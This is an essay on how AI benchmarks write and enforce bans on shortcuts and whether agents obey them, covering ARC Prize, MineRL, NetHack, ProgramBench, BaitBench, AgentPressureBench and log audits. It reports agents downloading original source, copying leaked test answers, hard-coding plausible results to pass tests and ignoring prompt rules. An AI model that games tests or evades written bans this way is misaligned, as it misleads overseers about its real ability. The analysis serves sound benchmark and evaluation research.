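Teams were allowed to use code, but not all of them did. ARC Prize gave its first interim prize to the three best open-source entries submitted by the end of June 2026. The first-place entry, "The Duck" by Tufa Labs, has a small open model play each game by writing and running Python. The second and third entries show pictures of the board to a different small model, which picks the next actions directly. The winner's advantage could come from code or from the other differences between the systems. Tufa Labs credited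 better base models and the use of images, and reported that the model did worse with tools written by hand than when it improvised.

Tufa Labs won the final round with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder's system, which reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard, also uses code. Its agents test ideas about a game's rules with short series of moves, then save the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and any reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so the score doesn't measure how much the scripts contributed.

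Both scores are higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, although the competition systems ran on far weaker hardware. The comparison is rough because the games were different and the competition teams could spend months preparing for this one benchmark. ARC Prize bans purpose-built harnesses to keep that kind of preparation out of the official scores.

### Choosing between the scores

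The Standard score suits researchers who want to compare models through an identical interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to developers who plan to build on a provider's API, because they would have the same memory features. PRO-LONG scores suit people who will give the agent a sandbox, and competition scores show what a dedicated team can do with an open model and limited hardware.

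Publishing the Standard and adapter scores separately works better than publishing only one set. If ARC Prize had published only the Standard scores, readers would have concluded that Astra could not reliably learn these games. With only the adapter scores, they would not have known how much Astra depends on its provider's memory features. The extra work is modest compared with the risk of error, since the harnesses already exist and the games are the same. The official scores lack a version with code, under either memory rule, on the semi-private games. The nearest substitute is Fox and colleagues' table, which covers one model on the public games.

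Labels also get lost when people repeat the scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the first came from the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's own summary table can mislead readers in the same way. Its single ARC-AGI-3 column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 100.00% for GPT-6.2, mixing the two conditions even though ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label them. Comparing these scores is like comparing exam scores with and without Python, except that the conditions differ in memory rather than access to an interpreter.

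### Whether Astra's shorthand counts as programming

Even without a code tool, Astra wrote some notes that look like code. In a game called s5i5, the player operates coloured mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate. Astra recorded the position of each control as `rotate=(49,18)`, like a programmer assigning a value to a variable. It wrote a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colours of the mechanisms. In another game, it recorded the player's position, what they were carrying and the direction they faced as `P=(24,20), empty, facing west`.

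ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language. It has seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

Using the shorthand is partly programming, because it involves choosing symbols for the parts of a game, stating its rules exactly and writing a plan as a series of operations. A benchmark can't prevent this by withholding an interpreter, and it would make little sense to try, because people also reason better with good notation.

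But nothing executed Astra's notes. If a plan called for extending one mechanism and retracting another, the model still had to predict where each would end up, and a mistake would waste moves. In the PRO-LONG runs, Python calculated this and could repeat the calculation thousands of times without error. The Tower of Hanoi tests showed how much execution matters, since DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from writing the procedure as code until an interpreter ran it. For a benchmark meant to separate reasoning from programming, checking whether a machine executes the notation is more workable than checking whether it looks like code.

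The notes are harder to reconcile with the principle of equal conditions. ARC Prize qualifies the PRO-LONG results by mentioning that testers had no scratch pad, but its Standard harness also lets models keep written notes. A reasonable defence is that people can hold a few rules and positions in their heads, while a model in that harness has nowhere else to put them. Astra's notes may go beyond that, because few people could remember exact coordinates for every control while playing.

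## How bans are written and enforced, and whether agents obey them

ARC Prize bans code by not giving agents a tool to run it. Designers who can't withhold the tool have to write a rule and check that participants follow it. The organisers of MineRL, a series of Minecraft competitions that ran from 2019 to 2021, found this checking harder than they expected. The shortcuts there came from the human teams, who could program an agent's behaviour by hand instead of training a model to learn it, as the competition required.

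### Minecraft and the ban on hand-written behaviour

Each team's agent had to obtain a diamond in a randomly generated Minecraft world within 15 minutes of game time. It received a small image of the world and a list of the items it carried. Before it could mine a diamond, it had to chop wood, craft a wooden pickaxe, mine stone and eventually craft an iron pickaxe. It earned points the first time it obtained each item, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond.

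Some of these steps are very easy to program. Crafting a wooden pickaxe takes one condition:

```python
if planks >= 3 and sticks >= 2 and table_nearby:
    craft("wooden_pickaxe")
```

The same step is hard for a model to learn because it happens only once per game, and only after several other steps have succeeded. By contrast, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) explains that learning worked better than written rules for chopping down a tree, since it is hard to write rules for finding a tree and walking up to it.

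The MineRL organisers wanted methods that would also work outside Minecraft. Their first rules, in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), required every submission to train a machine-learning model and discouraged hand-engineered features. For example, a team could not program its agent to switch behaviour after collecting a certain number of logs.

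*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the competition's limits on training time and the number of game frames were easy to enforce because they are quantities. Only the ban on hand-written behaviour was hard to check. Teams asked many questions about what it covered, and a committee spent more hours than planned reading their code.

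The rule let teams fix some of an agent's actions in advance as long as the choice did not depend on the state of the game, and all of the top nine teams shortened the list of possible actions in some way. The winner scored 61.61, and no team obtained a diamond.

For 2020, the organisers banned hand-specified actions altogether and also made them difficult to write (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*). A neural network converted the agent's actions and its list of items, but not the image, into strings of numbers without any readable meaning, and the organisers changed the conversion between rounds. A hand-written rule could therefore not test a condition such as `planks >= 3`, because the number of planks was no longer readable. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*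 (2021) describes the network as a randomised autoencoder, meaning that it learned to encode the data in a way another network could reverse.

The disguise made hand-coding harder, but people still had to review the code. In 2021 the organisers checked the teams' programs in both rounds and asked for clarification in doubtful cases. They also retroactively disqualified the winner of the 2020 competition for breaking the rules. That team had scored over 70, and the next best score was 39.55.

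### The same task with the ban lifted

The 2021 competition had two tracks. The research track kept the ban and the disguise. The new intro track allowed any technique short of modifying the game, and showed the actions and items in readable form. Several teams entered both:

| Team | Intro track | Research track, final round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |
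| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 8.84 |

The order of the top two teams changed with the rules. Agents in the intro track obtained the competition's first diamonds, including 21 by WinOrGoHome in 100 games.

The ban explains only part of the gap between the tracks. The research track limited training to 8 million frames, while WinOrGoHome trained its intro agent on 2.5 billion, about 300 times as many. That agent also learned its behaviour, although the team gave it a set of 20 useful actions and a more detailed system of rewards. X3's intro agent is better evidence of what hand-written code can do, because X3 programmed every stage except chopping trees.

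Kanervisto and colleagues consider the intro-track solutions less interesting academically because they don't generalise, but still recommend that other competitions run an unrestricted track beside the restricted one. The unrestricted track in their competition attracted newcomers and showed which parts of the task needed learning.

### NetHack, where hand-written bots could enter

The NetHack Challenge, also in 2021, let every team choose its method. NetHack is a dungeon game that generates a new dungeon for each attempt and ends when the character dies. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written bots took the first three places. The organisers ranked entries by median score because no agent came close to winning the game.

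The winning bot, AutoAscend, follows a list of priorities. It explores until it notices a monster, then fights, interrupting the fight if it needs emergency healing. It eats fresh corpses that are safe, turns to its rations when hungry, and prays when about to faint, but at most once every 500 turns. Hambro and colleagues explain that learned agents had trouble discovering long-term strategies like these, and that it was unclear how to give them the knowledge that human players share in guides.

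AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network track. This is modest by the standards of the game, in which beginners usually score no more than 2,000. However, *Dungeons and Data* (2022) places the bot, by median score, in the top 15% of human players who had ever scored above 2,000.

The entry that won the neural track was mostly hand-written, with a trained network only for fighting. It was eligible because the track required only "substantial use" of a neural network. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that symbolic approaches led neural ones by more than four times, perhaps because it does not count this hybrid as neural. With separate tracks, the organisers did not have to enforce a ban, but they still had to decide what counts as a learned agent.

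In both competitions, people wrote the code before the test, so the organisers could review each team's program once. An agent that writes its own code can take a different shortcut in every run.

### ProgramBench and the original source code

*ProgramBench* reports that agents took shortcuts in its early trials. The benchmark gives an agent a working program and its documentation, and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent may run the program any number of times. In the first trials it also had internet access and no explicit restrictions. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes worked out which public project the program came from and downloaded the original source. Less often, an attempt submitted the supplied program inside a thin wrapper.

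Neither result shows whether the agent can rebuild software, so the team first tried a written rule. The prompt prohibited looking up the source, but the agent kept its internet access, and language models judged its recorded commands. Nine judges, three from each of three model families, reviewed each run, and the run counted as a violation if at least five of them found one.

*ProgramBench*'s judges flagged 1% of GPT 5 mini's runs, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

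The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three models with high rates. Even judges who rarely make mistakes would disagree often, because one dissenter among the nine is presumably enough to count as a disagreement. If each judge independently erred on 5% of tasks, all nine would agree on only about 63% of them (0.95⁹), but the majority would be wrong on only about one task in 30,000.

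But the mistakes were not independent, because much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the rule. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries already on the machine. Five judges called this a violation, and four considered it legitimate because the libraries were not the project the agent had to rebuild. On another task, the same model consulted the project's public documentation online, and four of the nine judges objected. Adding judges would not settle such cases, because careful people could also disagree about them.

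The agents also seemed unsure what the rules allowed. While working on the video program FFmpeg, Sonnet 4.6 considered in its reasoning whether it could download a component stored in the same public project as FFmpeg's source. ProgramBench describes specifying the rules as a "cat-and-mouse game" with the more capable models, which found routes that the wording had not covered.

The team then blocked internet access. It also let agents run the supplied program but not read its contents, removed the project's version history, and built the agent's working environment separately from the one used to compile the source. Before testing a submission, the graders delete any copy of the original program. The written rules remain in the prompt, mainly to stop agents from wasting turns on things that can't work. The prompt also includes a warning that violators' records will go on an "online wall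 of shame".

These measures can't stop a model from recalling the original code from memory. Many of the projects are popular, so a model may have seen their source in training. To test for this, the team required solutions in a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed. The two Claude models may have been recalling code, or they may have worked less well in the other languages.

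### Judging the commands or auditing the run

*SpecFirst* uses the same 200 tasks and enforces its rules partly through a judge, which searches the agent's command history for particular kinds of action, such as downloading the project or running a disassembler (a tool that translates a finished program into readable instructions). This should produce fewer borderline cases than asking the judge whether the agent cheated, although a list can't cover violations nobody thought of.

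A run that breaks the rules scores zero, which discourages violations but makes the average harder to interpret. Suppose one agent passes 60% of the tests whenever it follows the rules, but breaks them on a fifth of the tasks. Its average is 48%, so it ranks below an agent that passes 50% and never breaks a rule. A reader who sees only the two averages would conclude that the second agent is better at rebuilding programs.

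*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of seven tasks in which an agent trains a machine-learning model on one graphics card within 40 to 120 minutes. The prompt contains nine rules. For example, agents may not use the internet, install packages or leave their working directory, and on six of the seven tasks they may not start from a model that someone else has trained.

Software enforces some of these rules. A timer stops the run, and the official score comes from a clean copy of the grading script outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the local copy. To enforce the other rules, the researchers compare the agent's output after each run with snapshots of its files and the record of its tool calls. They disqualify runs that broke the rules.

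Kampa and colleagues ran seven agents five times on each task, for a total of 245 runs. For each agent on each task, they report the average score and the share of runs that produced a valid score. If disqualified runs lower only the share of valid runs, as its definition suggests, readers can tell a weak agent from an unreliable one. They still can't tell from that share why runs failed, since a run can also end without a valid score if it crashes or the agent refuses to do the work.

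An audit is reliable only if its records are accurate. A judge reading the faulty tau-bench logs that Liu found could have blamed agents for things they never did.

### Adding a rule to the prompt

Measuring what a written rule achieves by itself requires running the same agents with and without it, which none of these benchmarks does. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three machine-learning tasks that contain planted shortcuts. In each task, the agent writes a program that makes predictions from a table of 50 measurements per row. The agent can check the program's score on a public test set as often as it likes. The researchers then score the program on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work.

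The shortcut in the first task depends on rows that belong to groups, such as all the records from one device. The value to predict is

value = (part that depends on the measurements) + (offset of the group) + noise

A program can't work out the offset from the measurements, but the same groups appear in the training data and the public test set, so it can get the offset by looking up each group's past values. The hidden test set contains only new groups. In the second task, the training data includes near-copies of the public test rows, with the same values to predict. The third task's labels are random coin flips, so a program can consistently beat 50% only by fitting the public answers.

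Seven agents did each task ten times at three sizes of dataset, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a rule that warned against leaks, duplicates, overlapping groups and similar shortcuts. Two language models judged whether the final program relied on a shortcut. The percentages below are the share of runs in which it did:

| Agent | Ordinary prompt | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
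| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the average shortcut rate by 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the drop. DeepSeek used shortcuts more often with the rule than without it. Each figure has a margin of error of eight to ten points, so the smaller changes mean little. Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, so its low rate is not a sign that it obeyed the rule.

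Most of the agents seem to have known they were taking shortcuts. In the runs that both judges counted as violations, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned the method in their notes. Prasad and colleagues also tried asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. This did not reduce shortcuts, which appeared in 56.3% of runs with the request and 55.6% without it.

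The figures for the ordinary prompt are weaker evidence of disobedience, because an agent that doesn't know the hidden test contains only new groups could reasonably think the lookup in the first task was good modelling. A company that predicts next month's orders from existing customers should use what it knows about each customer, and the lookup is the same calculation. The figures with the rule are stronger evidence because that prompt explicitly prohibited overlapping groups.

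### A rule that worked much better

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle competitions. The agent can open a file containing the correct answers for the public test set. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A hidden test set shows whether the model really improved.

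Thirteen agents did each task three times. In 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%, the agent used the public answers to raise its score, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. Stronger agents did this more often. By the last round, GPT-5.4 had done it in 97.1% of its runs, while one of the Llama models never did. When the user's requests were more insistent, the first violation came at round 4 on average instead of round 20.

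When Chen and colleagues added explicit wording against the shortcut to the prompt, the rate at which agents took it fell from 100% to 8.3%. They tested the wording under conditions where agents had always taken the shortcut, which is far from typical of the benchmark as a whole. The sample may have been small, since one violation in 12 runs would give 8.3%, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

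The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so they can't show why one rule worked and the other mostly failed. The most plausible reason is that "don't use the answers in this file" describes a specific action, and an agent knows whether it has opened the file. To follow a warning about leaks and overlapping groups, the agent has to recognise that its own method is an example and then give up a high-scoring model for one that scores worse. But the agents in BaitBench often did recognise that their methods were examples, so clarity can't be the full explanation.

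### How far this applies to loops and filters

In all of these experiments, the shortcut was an answer leaked directly or through the data. Programmatic shortcuts differ from leaked answers in ways that could make a ban more or less effective.

Models have seen many times in training that copying test answers is wrong, and a rule against it reminds them of that. No such standard forbids searching a file for a keyword, which a competent programmer would do and which the agents in the MExAS tests did without prompting. A ban on filters therefore has to overcome a habit that is useful almost everywhere else. However, "do not run Python" is at least as specific as "do not use this file", and AgentPressureBench suggests that agents follow specific rules fairly well.

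The closest evidence comes from Linghu and Wang's test with equations. The shortcut was code the agent wrote itself, and once a sentence in the prompt forbade using the recovered solution, no passing run relied on it. However, the test covered only one agent and one kind of problem, and the agent could already use the honest method well. An agent that has to read 1,000 messages has a much stronger reason to go back to filtering.

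Sharma and colleagues warned their agents not to use code generators for Brainfuck, but they also removed the shell, so their experiment didn't test whether a warning alone would have worked.

### Instructions in everyday programming

Developers often give coding agents standing instructions, such as which tests to run or how to name things, in a context file that the agent reads at the start of every session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents follow these instructions, using 621 versions of such files from 268 projects and 6,541 changes that agents had made to the code.

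The researchers chose explicit instructions that would leave visible evidence in the code. For each one, they had a language model write a script to check whether a change complied, and kept the script only if it passed a set of tests and agreed with at least one other script written independently. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they essentially never followed. Compliance varied with both the type of instruction and the agent.

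This split makes it hard to predict whether agents will obey a new ban. If agents always follow seven rules out of ten and never follow the other three, their average compliance is 70%, but no single rule has a 70% chance of working. A designer has to test the exact wording with the agents that will take the benchmark.

The method also could not have tested most bans on shortcuts, because it examines only the finished code. An agent that filtered 1,000 messages by keyword leaves the same kind of answer as one that read them, so telling the two apart requires looking at the trajectory.

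Voria and colleagues mention an earlier finding that agents choose tools named in a context file far more often than tools it doesn't name. Telling an agent to send each message to a reading tool might therefore work better than telling it to avoid regular expressions, although none of these studies compared the two.

### What a search of the logs found

Inspecting thousands of transcripts by hand takes too long. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts for violations and other behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged cases themselves. The transcripts came from three benchmarks. In AssistantBench, agents must find information on the web; in CORE-Bench, they must reproduce published research; and in SciCode, they must program scientific calculations.

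In eight known cases, an agent came across the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. These counts are minimums because checking flagged cases shows how many are real, but not how many violations the search missed.

Breaches of ordinary instructions were much more common. In more than 60% of failed runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer violated an explicit benchmark instruction. Few of these violations can have been attempts to cheat, since an agent gains nothing from a violation that makes it fail.

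Some violations were not the agent's fault. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an explanation and set a marker to "false", so an agent that followed them broke the benchmark's rule. Agents can also lose points by obeying a rule. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes applied this so strictly that it gave no answer when it had already found the right one.

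### Why parsing is harder to ban than the internet

ProgramBench's judges could not agree on what counted as looking up source code. Once ProgramBench cut off internet access, nobody had to decide why an agent wanted to visit a page.

There is no similar switch for parsing, the use of code to take a text apart. Suppose the agent with 1,000 customer messages writes four lines:

```python
messages = open("messages.txt").read().split("\n---\n")
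late = [m for m in messages if "late" in m]
labels = [ask_model(m) for m in messages]
total = labels.count("complaint")
```

The first line divides the file into messages, which anyone reading it would need to do. The second is a keyword filter. The third sends every message to a language model and stores its judgements, and the fourth counts the complaints. Neither a rule against matching text nor a rule against loops would forbid only the filter. The rule against matching text would also forbid the first and fourth lines, which compare strings too, and the rule against loops would also forbid the third.

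Which line is the shortcut also depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Bertsch and colleagues built OOLONG to test whether a model can keep a tally over a long text, so the fourth line does what the model is supposed to do itself. In a comprehension test, the same line would be harmless bookkeeping, like sorting the file by date.

Even the filter may be harmless. If the agent reads the messages in `late` first and then all the others, the filter has only changed the order. The agent might also run the filter at the end to look for complaints it had missed. The filter replaces reading only if the agent stops after the messages it returned. The command is the same in all three cases, so a judge has to follow what the agent did afterwards and work out whether the filter affected the answer. The MineRL committee had a similar task when it read programs to decide whether a team had specified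 behaviour by hand.

Designers can avoid some of this by replacing a rule about purpose with a limit on what the agent can do, as ProgramBench did. In the customer-message task, the agent could have one tool that opens a single message, another that records a label, and a third that sorts and counts the labels. It could then do the legitimate bookkeeping but have no way to run a filter. However, the designers would have to anticipate every legitimate need, such as grouping messages by customer, and provide a tool for it.

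### When the score includes obedience

If a benchmark relies on a written ban and some agents break it, the ranking depends on who obeyed. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let a be an agent's score when it follows the rule, s its score when it uses the shortcut, v the share of tasks on which it does so, and d the share of those violations that the designers detect and score as zero. Its average is

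(1 − v)·a + v·(1 − d)·s

Suppose an agent scores 50 by reading and 90 with a banned filter, and uses the filter on 40% of tasks. If caught violations score zero, the agent averages 66 when nobody checks, 48 when the designers catch half of the violations, and 30 when they catch all of them, although its reading ability is the same in each case. A competitor that also scores 50 by reading and never uses the filter would rank below it in the first case and above it in the other two.

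In this example, breaking the rule no longer raises an agent's expected score once the designers detect more than 44% of violations (1 − 50/90 ≈ 0.44). The threshold rises with the advantage the shortcut gives, reaching 89% for a task on which the agent scores 10 by reading and 90 with code. Tasks on large collections of text often have a gap like this, so an audit that misses a fifth of violations could still leave the agents that break the rule ahead.

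False alarms lower an honest agent's score. If the judges wrongly flag it on one task in ten, its score falls from 50 to 45. Agents that work in unusual but legitimate ways would probably lose the most, because the ProgramBench judges' disagreements were over ambiguous actions.

Obedience is worth measuring for its own sake. A company that tells an agent not to touch its customer database has good reason to ask how often the agent ignores such instructions, and BaitBench measures that kind of disobedience. But a single number can't measure both reading and obedience. A benchmark with a written ban would be easier to interpret if it published the violation rate next to the score on compliant runs. The score on compliant runs could still overstate an agent's ability, because agents may break the rule mostly on the hardest tasks, and those runs would be left out.
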